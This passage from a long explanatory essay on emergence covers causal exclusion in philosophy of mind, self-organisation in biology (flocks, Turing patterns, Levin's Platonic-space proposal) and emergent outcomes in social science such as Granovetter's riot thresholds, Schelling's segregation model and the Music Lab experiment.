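But the comparison with colour is imperfect, because shades of red differ only in colour, whereas two brain states underlying the same thirst may differ in ways that have nothing to do with thirst. Another objection is that proportionality may be a rule for choosing good explanations rather than a condition on being a cause. If the trained pigeon also pecks whenever a bell rings, "the tile was red or a bell rang" leaves out even more unnecessary detail than "the tile was red", yet nobody concludes that the redness of the tile wasn't the cause. A defender can answer that such either-or features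 are not genuine general features as red is, but then the account needs a separate test for which features are genuine.

### Causes as what makes a difference

According to the philosopher of science James Woodward, X causes Y, roughly, if intervening to change X, without affecting Y by any other route, would change Y. He applied this definition to experiments in which researchers used recordings of neurons in monkeys' brains to predict where a monkey intended to reach. Many firing patterns correspond to the same intention. Swapping one of these patterns for another would leave the reach unchanged, but changing the intention would change it. Woodward concluded that the intention is a better candidate for the cause than the exact pattern.

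Christian List and Peter Menzies gave a more formal version in 2009. One feature makes a difference to another if the second is present in the most similar situations where the first is present, and absent in the most similar situations where the first is absent. Suppose that N₁ and N₂ are brain states that both underlie thirst, and that N₃ does not:

| Situation | Brain state | Thirsty | Reaches for the glass |
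|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | N₁ | yes | yes |
| Most similar situation without N₁ | N₂ | yes | yes |
| Most similar situation without thirst | N₃ | no | no |

Thirst makes a difference to whether the person reaches, since without it the person would not have reached. The lower-level state N₁ makes no difference, because without it the person would have been in N₂ and would still have reached. Here the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, the reverse of what Kim argued. If the person would not have been thirsty without N₁, both would have made a difference. On this account, whether one cause excludes another depends on the facts of the case.

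The philosopher Michael Baumgartner objected that Woodward's definition rules out thirst as a cause of the reach. He argued that it requires a researcher testing the effect of thirst to hold fixed everything else that affects the reach, including the brain state. But thirst cannot change while the brain state stays the same. Woodward answered that the researcher need hold fixed only what could vary independently of thirst. This seems reasonable, since someone testing whether a warm bedroom disturbs sleep does not try to warm the air while keeping every molecule's motion the same.

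McLaughlin raises a difficulty about what counts as the same event. If an episode of thirst could not have started at any other time, then a person whose thirst had begun a second later would have had a different thirst. She would still have reached for the glass, so her reaching would not have depended on the thirst she actually had. People who rely on this kind of dependence therefore need a looser idea of events, and Wilson does not say whether she accepts one.

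Difference-making gives thirst a kind of autonomy that a mere subset of powers does not, but only for some effects. The path of the hand, measured to a thousandth of a millimetre, would probably have been slightly different under N₂. N₁ therefore makes a difference to that exact path, which thirst alone does not fix. So thirst causes the person to reach, but the brain state causes the exact motion of the atoms in the arm. This is a very modest form of downward causation, and it does not threaten causal closure.

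Kim could reply that whatever produces the exact motion thereby produces the reach, since in this case the reach is nothing more than the motion. For him, a cause has to produce its effect, and it is not enough for the effect to depend on it. The philosopher Barry Loewer answered that Kim was simply assuming this view of causation. Examples do not easily settle the disagreement. If a gardener does not water a plant and it dies, the death depends on the gardener's failure, but the failure does not seem to produce anything. People who call the failure a cause have some reason to side with Loewer, although they could say that "cause" has two meanings.

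### Chemistry and biology

The exclusion argument does not depend on thirst being mental. If we substitute a virus for the thirst and an arrangement of atoms for the brain state, the virus seems to have no part in causing influenza. Critics of Kim took this as a sign that one of the premises is false, since people have better reason to believe that viruses cause illness than to believe any general principle about overdetermination. Ned Block added that if physics has no lowest level, the argument would rule out causes at every level, because there would always be a lower level to exclude them.

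Kim answered that thirst and its brain state are properties of the same person, whereas a table and its atoms are things of different sizes. A ten-kilogram table can have effects that no single atom in it can have, and a water molecule has powers that hydrogen and oxygen atoms lack. The argument therefore does not imply that any of the molecule's atoms causes what the molecule causes.

This is true, but the competing cause is all of the molecule's atoms in their arrangement, as in Merricks's argument about the baseball. McLaughlin points out that particles arranged as a mountain are together on the same scale as the mountain. Paolini Paoletti (2026), in *Weak emergence and external relations*, argues that the base of anything weakly emergent must include external relations, such as distance, which the natures of the related things do not determine. Kim included the arrangement too. He thought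 that being a water molecule is the property of having certain atoms bonded in a certain way, so there is only one property and no competition between causes.

Kim treated much of biology similarly, using what he called functional reduction. Scientists first define a property by what it does. A gene, for example, is whatever passes on inherited traits. Then they find what does this job, which in humans is DNA, and explain how it works. Since the gene is the DNA, its effects are the DNA's effects. Kim gave Block the same answer, because if the properties at two levels are identical, no causal power can drain from one to the other.

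Kim's answer leaves chemistry and biology with causes. A doctor who says that a gene caused a disease can be right, but only because the gene is not distinct from its chemistry. Genes are also multiply realisable, meaning that they can be made of different molecules, and some viruses have genes made of RNA rather than DNA. Kim accepted that reduction would therefore be local, with a separate account for each kind of case. Gozzano (2024), in *The Emerging Limits of Emergentism*, recalls Kim's comparison with jade, a single name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If "gene" is like "jade", a general law about genes is several laws that share a word, and biologists would lose the explanation of why such different molecules behave alike in heredity.

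Gozzano argues against weak emergence by appealing to regularities in sensation. Sensations vary with the strength of a stimulus according to fairly precise laws, so whatever underlies them must vary in a matching way. He concludes that mental features cannot be indifferent to what realises them and so, in many cases, cannot be weakly emergent. Wilson replies that her account does not require such indifference. It requires each brain state underlying pain to have the powers of pain, which is enough to preserve the regularities. Her reply succeeds, but a reductionist can then ask why pain is not simply whatever those brain states have in common.

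Kim thought that functional reduction does not work for everything. Thirst, understood as a state that makes people seek water, can be identified with whatever in the brain does that job. But he thought that the way thirst feels cannot be reduced like this, because no description of what a state does settles how it feels. Since he would not give up causal closure, he concluded that thirst still moves the arm but that its unpleasant feel, like other felt qualities, probably has no effects.

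## Emergence in biology

In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, nobody knew whether life needed anything beyond chemistry. The German biologist Hans Driesch thought he had experimental evidence that it did. In 1891 he shook two-celled sea urchin embryos apart, expecting each cell to grow into half a larva. Instead, each grew into a complete but smaller larva. Driesch reasoned that cutting a machine in two could not produce two complete machines, so something other than a machine must be directing the embryo. He called it an entelechy and thought it was immaterial but steered chemical reactions.

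Broad rejected vitalism. Like the mechanists, he thought a living body differs from dead matter only in its organisation, but he doubted that anyone could deduce its behaviour from its chemistry.

Later work on sea urchins supported the mechanists. The first two divisions split the egg from top to bottom, so each cell gets a share of everything in it. The third division runs across the middle. When the Swedish embryologist Sven Hörstadius separated the upper cells from the lower ones, the upper half grew into a hollow ball with no gut. An entelechy that restores missing parts should have restored the gut, whereas the failure is expected if development depends on what each half contains. Chemists found similar evidence. Louis Pasteur had tied fermentation to living cells, but in 1897 Eduard Buchner fermented sugar with juice pressed from ground-up yeast.

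These results are evidence against an added ingredient in living things, but not against Broad's view, since he never proposed one. When biologists today call something emergent, they usually mean that its order arises without central control, and seldom that nobody could deduce it from its parts.

### Flocks without leaders

*Self-Organization in Biological Systems* (Scott Camazine and colleagues, 2001) defines a pattern as self-organised if it arises only from interactions among the parts, and each part follows rules that use local information and don't refer to the overall pattern. The book contrasts these patterns with ones that depend on a leader, blueprint, recipe or template.

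Starlings turn so nearly in unison that the ornithologist Edmund Selous suggested in 1931 that they might read one another's thoughts. Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics researcher, showed in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (1987) that much less would do. Each of his simulated birds, or "boids", follows three rules:

1. Avoid colliding with nearby boids.
2. Match their speed and direction.
3. Steer towards the centre of the nearby group.

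Avoiding collisions takes priority, because averaging conflicting instructions could send a boid straight into a wall. Boids also respond only to those nearby, because in an early version they steered towards the centre of the entire flock, which made scattered flocks converge on a single point. With local information, a flock can split around an obstacle and rejoin on the other side, although no rule covers splitting. Reynolds sometimes directed the flock's route by giving all the boids a target to fly towards, but he did not direct its formation.

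The simulation shows that these rules are enough to produce something that looks like a flock, but not that birds follow them. Michele Ballerini and colleagues (2008) looked for evidence in real flocks in *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behavior Depends on Topological Rather than Metric Distance*. They photographed starlings over Rome with synchronised cameras and matched the birds across the images to find their three-dimensional positions in flocks of up to 2,600 birds.

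Photographs do not show what rule a bird follows, so Ballerini and colleagues looked for statistical evidence of one. A starling's nearest neighbour is usually to one side and seldom directly ahead or behind. If birds ignored one another, it would be equally likely to be in any direction. This bias weakened for the second- and third-nearest neighbours and disappeared on average after the sixth or seventh, which the researchers took as the limit of a bird's direct interactions.

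They then asked whether the limit was a distance or a number of birds. Their ten flocks differed in density, with the average distance to the nearest neighbour ranging from 0.68 to 1.51 metres. A fixed distance that took in seven neighbours in the tightest flock would take in about 7 × (0.68/1.51)³, or 0.6, in the loosest. Instead, the number of neighbours each starling responded to stayed roughly constant, while the distance in metres grew with the spacing. In their simulations, flocks in which each bird tracked a fixed number of neighbours also held together better when a predator attacked than flocks that used a fixed distance.

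The comparison between dense and sparse flocks is good evidence against a fixed interaction distance. The figure of six or seven neighbours is less secure, because it assumes that the directional bias measures interaction. William Bialek and colleagues (2012) fitted a statistical model to starlings' flight directions and got about 21 neighbours. Simulations suggested that this method overestimates the number when birds change places, and correcting for that reduced the estimate to about eight. The birds' positions also don't show whether a starling matches its neighbours' direction or only keeps its distance from them.

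Yael Katz and colleagues (2011) tracked small shoals of golden shiners, a freshwater fish, to estimate how each fish responded to the others. The fish sped up, slowed down and turned according to where their neighbours were. Katz and colleagues found no evidence of a separate rule for matching direction, although the fish did line up. Reynolds's second rule may therefore be unnecessary, at least for this species. Different rules can produce similar groups, so a realistic simulation is weak evidence about which rules the animals follow.

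### Turing's reaction and diffusion patterns

Embryos raise Driesch's problem more directly, because cells that start out alike must become different in the right places. In *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis* (1952), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that two chemicals could produce these differences by reacting and diffusing. This was surprising because diffusion normally evens out concentrations, as when a drop of ink spreads through water.

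One of Turing's examples has two cells, each containing chemicals X and Y. Each cell produces X at the rate 5X − 6Y + 1 and Y at the rate 6X − 7Y + 1, where a negative rate means that the cell destroys more than it makes. X therefore promotes both chemicals and Y suppresses both. When X and Y both equal 1, the rates are zero, and an isolated cell returns to this balance after a small disturbance.

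Now let the chemicals leak between the two cells. X flows at 0.5 times the difference in concentration and Y at 4.5 times the difference. Suppose the first cell happens to have slightly more of both:

| | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of X | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| X from reactions | +0.18 | −0.18 |
| X from leakage | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| **Net change in X** | **+0.12** | **−0.12** |
| Amount of Y | 1.02 | 0.98 |
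| Y from reactions | +0.22 | −0.22 |
| Y from leakage | −0.18 | +0.18 |
| **Net change in Y** | **+0.04** | **−0.04** |

Both differences keep doubling until something runs out. Y would normally limit X in the first cell, but most of the extra Y moves into the second cell and suppresses X there.

In a sheet of many cells, the same process works roughly as follows:

1. By chance, one spot has slightly more of the chemical that promotes its own production (the activator).
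2. The activator makes more of itself, and also more of the chemical that suppresses it (the inhibitor).
3. The inhibitor spreads faster, so the activator wins at the spot itself but loses in the area around it.
4. Beyond the inhibitor's reach, another spot can form.

The rates of reaction and diffusion set the distance between spots, so no cell needs a map.

Turing had no experimental example. Chemists in Bordeaux produced the first clear one in 1990, a stationary pattern of spots in a gel. The pattern formed partly because a substance in the gel bound the activator and slowed its diffusion.

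Turing's theory can be tested in living things by observing the spacing of their patterns. If the spacing is fixed, a growing animal should gain new stripes instead of just stretching the ones it has. Shigeru Kondo and Rihito Asai reported in 1995 that new stripes appeared between the old ones as young angelfish grew, and that in another species the points where stripes branch moved along the body as in their simulations. Rushikesh Sheth and colleagues (2012) removed certain developmental genes, step by step, from mice that already lacked another gene that limits the number of digits. The mice grew more and thinner digits, up to 14 on a paw. This is expected if the genes adjust the spacing of a Turing pattern, but hard to explain if each digit has its own separate instruction.

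Jelena Raspopovic and colleagues (2014) identified molecules that could form a Turing system in the mouse paw. Drugs that blocked two of these signals changed the digits in cultured limbs much as the group's model predicted. In zebrafish, however, the stripes seem to depend largely on pigment cells that touch one another through long projections. The mathematics is similar, but the cells do much of what diffusing chemicals do in Turing's model.

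A regular pattern is not enough to show that Turing's mechanism produced it. A fruit fly embryo develops seven neat stripes of a protein called Even-skipped through a process closer to following a template. Separate stretches of DNA control different stripes, and they respond to concentrations of other proteins that already vary along the embryo's length.

### What "emergent" adds to a known mechanism

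The mouse's digits are thus emergent in the sense of self-organised, while the fly's stripes are not. This is a difference in mechanism, and a biologist who knows the mechanisms can describe it without the word "emergent". Philosophers of biology disagree about whether there is anything more to say.

In *Emergence and Its Place in Nature* (2005), Fred Boogerd and colleagues apply Broad's definition to networks of chemical reactions in cells. They accept that every property of a cell can be explained by what its parts do inside the cell. But they argue that what a part does there may be impossible to predict, even in principle, from how it behaves in isolation or in simpler systems. If so, some of the cell's properties are emergent even though biologists can explain them mechanistically.

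In 2000 Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler put a ring of three genes into bacteria, each producing a protein that switches off the next gene. Two genes that switch each other off can settle with one on and the other off. Three in a ring cannot settle this way, because if A is on, then B is off, so C is on, and C switches A off. The researchers linked the ring to a fluorescent protein, and many of the bacteria glowed and dimmed in a cycle lasting over two hours.

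No gene in Elowitz and Leibler's ring oscillates by itself, but they used general equations for how proteins repress genes to work out which kinds of ring would oscillate before they built one. The oscillation is therefore not emergent in Boogerd and colleagues' sense if those equations count as knowledge of the parts. Boogerd and colleagues could answer that a real cell puts its enzymes into conditions that no simpler system does. But a biochemist could in principle recreate each of those conditions in a test tube, so whether the behavior counts as emergent depends on how thoroughly one may study a part and still call it isolated.

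For the philosopher Sandra Mitchell, a property can be emergent even if it can be deduced from the parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her remark about ant colonies and flocks that "interaction among the parts generates properties which none of the individual components possess". This is close to the broad definition, but Mitchell adds feedback. In a model she developed with the biologist Robert Page, worker insects differ in how strong a stimulus they need before they start a task, and each one that starts reduces the stimulus for the rest.

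Honeybees cooling a hot nest are an example of emergence. The most sensitive bees start fanning their wings first, and others join only if the temperature keeps rising. As the air cools, they stop one after another. If every bee responded at the same temperature, they would all start and stop together, and the nest temperature would swing. Julia Jones and colleagues (2004) found that genetically diverse colonies kept their nests at a steadier temperature than genetically uniform ones.

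Mitchell's definition counts Turing's two cells as emergent, although Turing worked out their behaviour with simple algebra. The definition also has practical consequences for genetics. Mitchell points out that when geneticists delete a gene and see no change, the gene may still have a function, because the rest of the network may have reorganised to compensate. The effect of removing a part can therefore be a poor guide to what the part normally does.

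In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver explains biological systems by their mechanisms and mostly avoids the word "emergent". He defines a mechanism as a set of parts whose organised activities produce a behaviour of the whole. He counts something as a working part if changing it changes the whole's behaviour and changing the whole's behaviour changes it. For example, pufferfish poison stops a nerve cell from firing by blocking its sodium channels, and making the cell fire opens those channels. Craver accepts that organised wholes can do things their parts cannot, but "emergent" also suggests something that no mechanism could explain.

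Craver and William Bechtel (2007) treat downward causation in the same way. When someone starts playing tennis, their muscle cells take up more glucose, which looks like a whole person acting on cells. But playing tennis partly consists of muscle cells contracting, and the contractions use energy, which makes the cells take up glucose. The causes run from earlier events to later ones, and the person is related to the cells as a whole to its parts.

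Once biologists know a mechanism, they lose very little by avoiding the word "emergent," as Craver does. The word is more useful before then, when it suggests studying interactions instead of searching for a leader or a controlling gene. Mitchell's warning about deleted genes is still useful afterwards, but "the network compensates" expresses it more precisely.

### Levin's non-physical patterns

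Driesch's question has recently returned in a new form through the work of Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University who makes living things that natural selection never shaped. Quanta Magazine's *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (2026) describes "anthrobots", clusters of human cells that swim around and repair damaged nerve tissue. It also describes flatworms that grew two heads after Levin bathed them in a chemical. When he cut them up, each piece grew into another two-headed worm, as did the pieces of later generations, until a different chemical reversed the change.

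In *Ingressing Minds* (September 2026), Levin proposed that such forms and behaviours draw on a structured space of non-physical patterns. He proposed that some are fixed truths like those of mathematics, while others are active enough to count as kinds of minds. He thinks minds relate to bodies as mathematical facts relate to physics, and that both machines and organisms draw on the patterns.

He gave the reasoning step by step in *A short argument on Platonic Space* (2026), which begins roughly as follows:

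1. Some facts are not physical. The value of the number e, for example, would be the same if the constants of physics were different.
2. People discover these facts and do not create them.
3. The facts matter in physics, biology and computing, and evolution can exploit them without having to pay for them.

The ring of three genes illustrates the third step. It is a logical truth that an odd number of switches in a ring, each turning off the next, has no stable arrangement of on and off. Evolution did not have to produce that truth to use it. But proteins binding to DNA still cause every change in the ring. At least in this example, one can accept all three steps without concluding that the truth acts on the proteins, let alone that some patterns are minds.

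The patterns Levin describes do not depend on the bodies in which they appear, so his view is not a form of emergence as philosophers usually define it. He said in *Symposium on the Platonic Space* (2025) that he hoped to go beyond emergence as a framework. In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, he accepts that dualist models like his are "very out of favor".

Levin's view of these patterns faces a difficulty much like the one Kim raised for mental causes. If the patterns make cells move in ways that physics would not predict, causal closure is false and experimenters should be able to find the discrepancy. If physics predicts all the movements, the patterns may help to explain why certain forms are possible, but they don't cause the movements. Levin has not reported such a discrepancy. His group had earlier shown that the chemical used to make two-headed worms blocks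 gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange ions and small molecules. The altered body plan persists as a physical state of the tissue.

The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne (2026), in *More wrongheaded non-naturalism in biology*, calls Levin's theory untestable and compares it to arguments for intelligent design. He has no explanation of his own for anthrobots, but reports that some biologists think the anthrobots' behaviour may date from when their ancestors were single cells. Biologists could test this idea but have not yet. Coyne adds that Levin's worms reproduce asexually, which could let them pass on changes that sexual reproduction would usually erase. He had not read Levin's paper when he wrote this, so the alternatives he mentions carry more weight than his verdict on the theory. Levin maintains that his ideas are already guiding research, though a false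 idea can also lead to good experiments.

In a recorded discussion, *conversation with david resnik 1*, Levin says that calling such regularities "simply emergent" is defeatist, because it treats them as a random collection of surprises rather than something to study systematically. He admits that he cannot disprove that view. David Resnik replies that mathematical patterns could exist in the physical world. His answer seems right, since biologists can map which forms cells can take, and look for order among them, without deciding whether the map describes a separate realm.

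People with different metaphysical views draw on the same experiments. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) discusses frog skin cells that assemble into moving "xenobots", and agrees with Levin that reductionists cannot explain them. But it rejects his Platonic space and holds that the organism finds solutions because it is a conscious subject. If the results fit both accounts equally well, they do not favour either.

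The chemist Leroy Cronin and the physicist Sara Walker take nearly the opposite view from Levin in *The Physics of Causation* (2026), which came out before his September paper and does not mention him. Their assembly theory gives each object an index, the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it if pieces already made can be reused. Building the word "banana" one letter at a time takes five steps, but making "na" once and reusing it takes four. By their model, a sample of 10²⁰ molecules formed without selection should contain no detectable amount of any molecule with an index above 13. Taxol, a complex molecule that yew trees make in quantity, has an index of 23, so they treat its abundance as evidence of a long evolutionary history.

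The figure of 13 is not an independent prediction, because Cronin and Walker set the model's rate of branching to match the highest index found in non-living samples. Their philosophical claims go further than these measurements. They deny that a fixed space of possibilities exists outside the world, and hold that what is possible at a given time depends on what already exists. They describe top-down causation as one of the "effective properties characterizing some of our descriptions", and say that calling life emergent has "made little headway" in explaining its origin.

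Cronin and Walker's argument against top-down causes depends on their claims that physics previously lacked a fundamental notion of cause and that assembly theory supplies one. Readers who doubt these claims can still accept the conclusion, because Craver and Bechtel's account of the tennis player supports it without new physics.

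## Emergence in social science

Traffic jams and clothing fashions arise without anyone planning them, just as bees cool a nest without being directed. Social scientists disagree about whether there are facts about societies beyond the facts about individuals and the relations between them.

Herd immunity shows why an account of emergence has to include the relations between people. Rizi puts the number of people that one measles case infects, where nobody is immune, at about fifteen. If everyone mixes evenly, outbreaks die out once more than about 93 per cent of the population (1 − 1/15) is immune, because each case then leads to fewer than one new case on average. No single person has herd immunity, so it is emergent in the broad sense. It also depends on who meets whom, because measles can still spread through a cluster of unvaccinated families in a well-vaccinated town. But someone who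 knew who was immune and who met whom could work out whether the town was safe. Laws, languages and money are harder cases, because they seem to act on the people whose behaviour makes them up.

### Durkheim and the individualists

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim made the classic case for distinct social facts in *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895, English translation 1982). Critics had objected that social life can exist only in individual minds because a society contains only people. In the preface to the second edition, Durkheim answered that nobody reasons this way about other things. Bronze is hard, although the copper, tin and lead in it are soft or malleable. A cell contains only chemical particles, but the whole cell feeds and reproduces, which its carbon and nitrogen cannot do. He concluded that when elements combine, the new phenomena belong to the whole. He argued that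 a society's ways of thinking therefore belong to the society and not to its members, so studying individual minds cannot explain them.

Durkheim also pointed out that people inherit most institutions from earlier generations, so they cannot learn why those institutions exist by examining their own minds. In *Suicide* (1897), he noted that each European country's suicide rate stayed fairly steady from year to year, although different people died each year.

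Durkheim's comparison of society with bronze supports less than he wanted, because the hardness of bronze belongs to the whole alloy but still follows from its parts and their arrangement. Tin atoms are larger than copper atoms and distort the crystal, which makes it harder for layers of atoms to slide past one another. Durkheim contrasted society with minds in isolation, but few of his opponents thought that people in isolation could explain society. A steady suicide rate is also weak evidence for a separate social cause, since the average of many individual decisions will be steady if people's circumstances change slowly.

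Methodological individualists hold that explanations in social science must ultimately refer to what individuals do and why. The German sociologist Max Weber, writing in the early twentieth century, treated states and companies as ways individuals organise their actions, because in his view only individuals act for reasons an observer can understand. He accepted that a modern state exists partly because people act on the belief that it exists.

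In a 1957 article, the British philosopher J. W. N. Watkins distinguished "half-way" explanations from "rock-bottom" ones. An economist who explains inflation by full employment gives a half-way explanation. A rock-bottom explanation would deduce the inflation from the dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations of individuals.

The economist Friedrich Hayek was an individualist who mainly studied order that nobody plans. In a 1945 essay, he imagined that tin becomes scarce somewhere in the world. Its price rises, and people everywhere use less of it, although hardly any of them know what has happened. Ross McKenzie quotes the economist Paul Lewis, who interprets Hayek as treating this coordination as an emergent property of the market. People can coordinate in this way only when they deal with one another under rules of contract, tort and property law.

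Watkins could accept all of this, as long as a legal rule counts as a relation between individuals. The American philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum had argued in 1955 that such concepts cannot be translated into talk about individuals. To explain to someone who has never seen a bank why a teller gives a customer money in exchange for a slip of paper, one must mention the banking system. Replacing "teller" with a description of what certain people do and believe only brings in further institutions, such as deposits and legal tender.

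Mandelbaum was probably right that statements about banks cannot be fully translated into statements about individuals, but it does not follow that a bank is anything more than people, their habits and expectations, and some objects. Biologists cannot translate "heart" into a list of atoms either. Nagel's model of reduction requires principles that link the vocabularies of the two theories, not synonyms.

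### A riot that depends on one person

Even someone who knows people's motives exactly can fail to predict what a group will do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the American sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, each deciding whether to riot. Joining becomes less risky as more people join, because the police are less likely to catch any one of them. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins.

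Suppose one person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and the two of them bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds differ by only one point in one person's threshold.

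The rule behind both cases is short. Let r(t) be the proportion of the crowd rioting at step t, and let F(x) be the proportion whose thresholds are no higher than x. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the first crowd, F(1%) is 2%, so the riot grows. In the second, F(1%) is 1%, so it stops.

Granovetter found the same result in less artificial crowds, whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is just under 12.2, about six people riot, but nearly everyone does when it is just over 12.2.

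Chance can have a similar effect. Suppose that thresholds in a city are spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent, and that crowds of 100 form at random. The probability that a crowd contains nobody with a threshold of 0 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. In another 14 per cent of cases, the crowd contains exactly one person with a threshold of 0 but nobody with a threshold of 1. About half of all crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, while others from the same city may produce many more, so two cities with identical populations can have quite different histories.

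Friendships also affect who joins a riot. If people give their friends' behaviour twice the weight of strangers', someone with a threshold of 50 per cent may join when only 48 of 100 people are rioting. If 15 of that person's 20 friends are rioting, the weighted count is 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent. In Granovetter's simulations, friendships usually reduced the riot from 100 people to one.

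These results count against any explanation that infers a shared motive from a shared action or uses only average attitudes. They are compatible with Watkins's view, because the thresholds and friendships are facts about individuals and their relations, and the outcome follows from them. The simple version isn't even weakly emergent by Bedau's definition, since we can find the outcome by comparing F(r) with r, without simulating the riot.

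Granovetter deliberately did not ask where thresholds come from. Durkheim's followers can reply that a person's threshold depends on policing, law and custom, so the facts about individuals already include social facts. The model is also hard to test. If someone joins a riot after nine others, observers learn only that the person's threshold was no higher than nine.

### Schelling's neighbourhoods

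In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the American economist Thomas Schelling asked what happens when people care a little about who their neighbours are. He placed 35 stars and 35 zeros in a row in random order. Each was satisfied if at least four of its eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, were of its own kind. Initially 26 were dissatisfied. He moved each of these in turn to the nearest place that would satisfy it, then moved any that had become dissatisfied in the meantime.

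After two rounds everyone was satisfied, and the row consisted of six solid blocks of 6 to 16 members. On average, 81.5 per cent of each member's neighbours were of the same kind, and 30 of the 70 had no neighbours of the other kind. Yet a strict alternation of stars and zeros would also have satisfied everyone. Each move makes the old place less attractive to others of the mover's kind and the new place more attractive, so small clusters grow.

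Schelling then tried a board of 208 squares with 138 counters, zeros and stars, where a counter's neighbours are those on the surrounding squares. When the counters were placed at random, about half of their neighbours were of their own kind. In one run with a rule requiring at least half for every counter, the share rose to five-sixths for the zeros and four-fifths for the stars. The proportion of counters with no neighbours of the other kind rose from about 10 to 40 per cent.

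How mild the preferences can be and still produce strong segregation depends on the version of the model. In Schelling's trials by hand, a demand that one-third of neighbours be alike produced only slight segregation, with like neighbours outnumbering unlike ones by less than 1.5 to one, while a demand for one-half produced a ratio of more than four to one. McKenzie reports that 30 per cent is enough in a later version. A demand for one-half is not especially mild, since it means nobody will accept being outnumbered locally, but it is still surprising that everyone ends up far more segregated than they asked to be.

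A city's segregation is therefore poor evidence of what its residents want. But it doesn't follow that mild preferences caused the segregation of actual cities. In the notebook page *The Schelling Model* (2012), Shalizi praises the model's beauty but says that it has nothing to do with how racial segregation arose in America. Until 1948 American courts enforced agreements not to sell houses to black buyers, and federal agencies long refused to insure mortgages in black neighbourhoods. Schelling left organised discrimination and income differences out of his model, and said that the individual choices he did model might rank only third, after those two.

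### Eight histories of the same songs

Granovetter's crowds were hypothetical, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied a similar process in real people in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They wanted to know why hit songs are so much more successful than other songs even though experts cannot predict which songs will be hits.

The Music Lab website offered 48 songs by little-known bands to 14,341 participants, mostly Americans under 25. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and download it. The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of them to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the others among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. These visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. All the download counts started at zero, so the worlds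 were in effect eight runs from the same starting point.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. In the first run, with 7,149 people, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, with 7,192, visitors to the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column with the most popular at the top. The researchers measured two things:

- **Inequality.** They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 if one song has nearly all of them. In both runs, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group. The inequality was greater in the second run.
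- **Unpredictability.** They took the average difference in a song's share of downloads between pairs of worlds. It was larger than the difference between two random halves of the independent group, and larger again in the second run.

Quality, which the researchers measured by a song's popularity in the independent group, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Duncan Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which came 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another.

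The random assignment makes this good evidence that seeing other people's choices changes which songs succeed. The comparison between the two runs is harder to interpret, because putting a song at the top of a list may attract clicks even from people who don't care how popular it is. The second run also had about twice the proportion of women as the first. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, got similar results from a different and generally older group of 2,930 people.

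Asking each visitor in private which songs they liked would not have predicted the hits. Durkheim was right that a group's verdict can differ from the sum of its members' separate verdicts. But each world's hits came from individual choices, the order in which visitors arrived and what they saw on the screen.

Salganik and Watts also describe a case in which individual psychology suggests the wrong collective outcome. A lower starting price in an auction can lead to a higher final price, partly because it attracts more bidders, even though people tend to value something more highly when they see a high price for it.

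### Rational buyers and market demand

Economists usually assume that a person with a fixed income buys less of most things when the price rises. In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that a market of such people will not necessarily buy less.

A small example shows how it can fail. Herders own 100 kilograms of meat, weavers own 100 metres of cloth, and the two groups trade. Herders want to end up with two kilograms of meat for every metre of cloth, and weavers with two metres of cloth for every kilogram of meat. Each group gets as much as it can afford in those proportions.

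| Price of 1 kg of meat | Herders want | Weavers want | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ metre of cloth | 50 kg | 40 kg | 90 kg |
| 1 metre | 66.7 kg | 33.3 kg | 100 kg |
| 2 metres | 80 kg | 25 kg | 105 kg |

At a price of two metres of cloth per kilogram, for instance, the herders' meat is worth 200 metres. A bundle of two kilograms of meat and a metre of cloth costs five metres, so they can afford 40 bundles, containing 80 kilograms of meat. The weavers can afford 25 of their own bundles, which contain 25 kilograms of meat.

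Total demand for meat rises with its price because a higher price makes the herders richer, and they are the ones who like meat. At a price of one metre, supply equals demand, but the balance is unstable. If the price rises slightly, people want more meat than there is, which pushes the price up further.

The general theorem concerns excess demand, the amount by which people want more of a good than there is. Almost any rule that gives the excess demand for every good at every set of prices matches the combined demand of some possible economy of rational consumers. The rule must change continuously with prices, depend only on relative prices, and make the total value of all the excesses and shortfalls zero, since people spend exactly what they have. The result ignores prices close to zero and applies to economies with at least as many consumers as goods.

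Individual rationality alone does not guarantee that a market has a single equilibrium of supply and demand, or that prices will move towards it. Some economists took this to show that theories of whole economies cannot treat everyone as one average consumer.

The theorem shows what could happen in a market without showing what usually happens. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that rationality does restrict market data if economists know both the prices and what each person owns. Werner Hildenbrand used household surveys to argue that spending patterns vary enough with income for market demand to fall as prices rise. Both replies restore predictions by adding facts about individuals, such as who owns what. The theorem therefore supports the view that rational choice is not enough to explain markets, but not the view that facts about individuals are not enough.

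### Whether growing a pattern explains it

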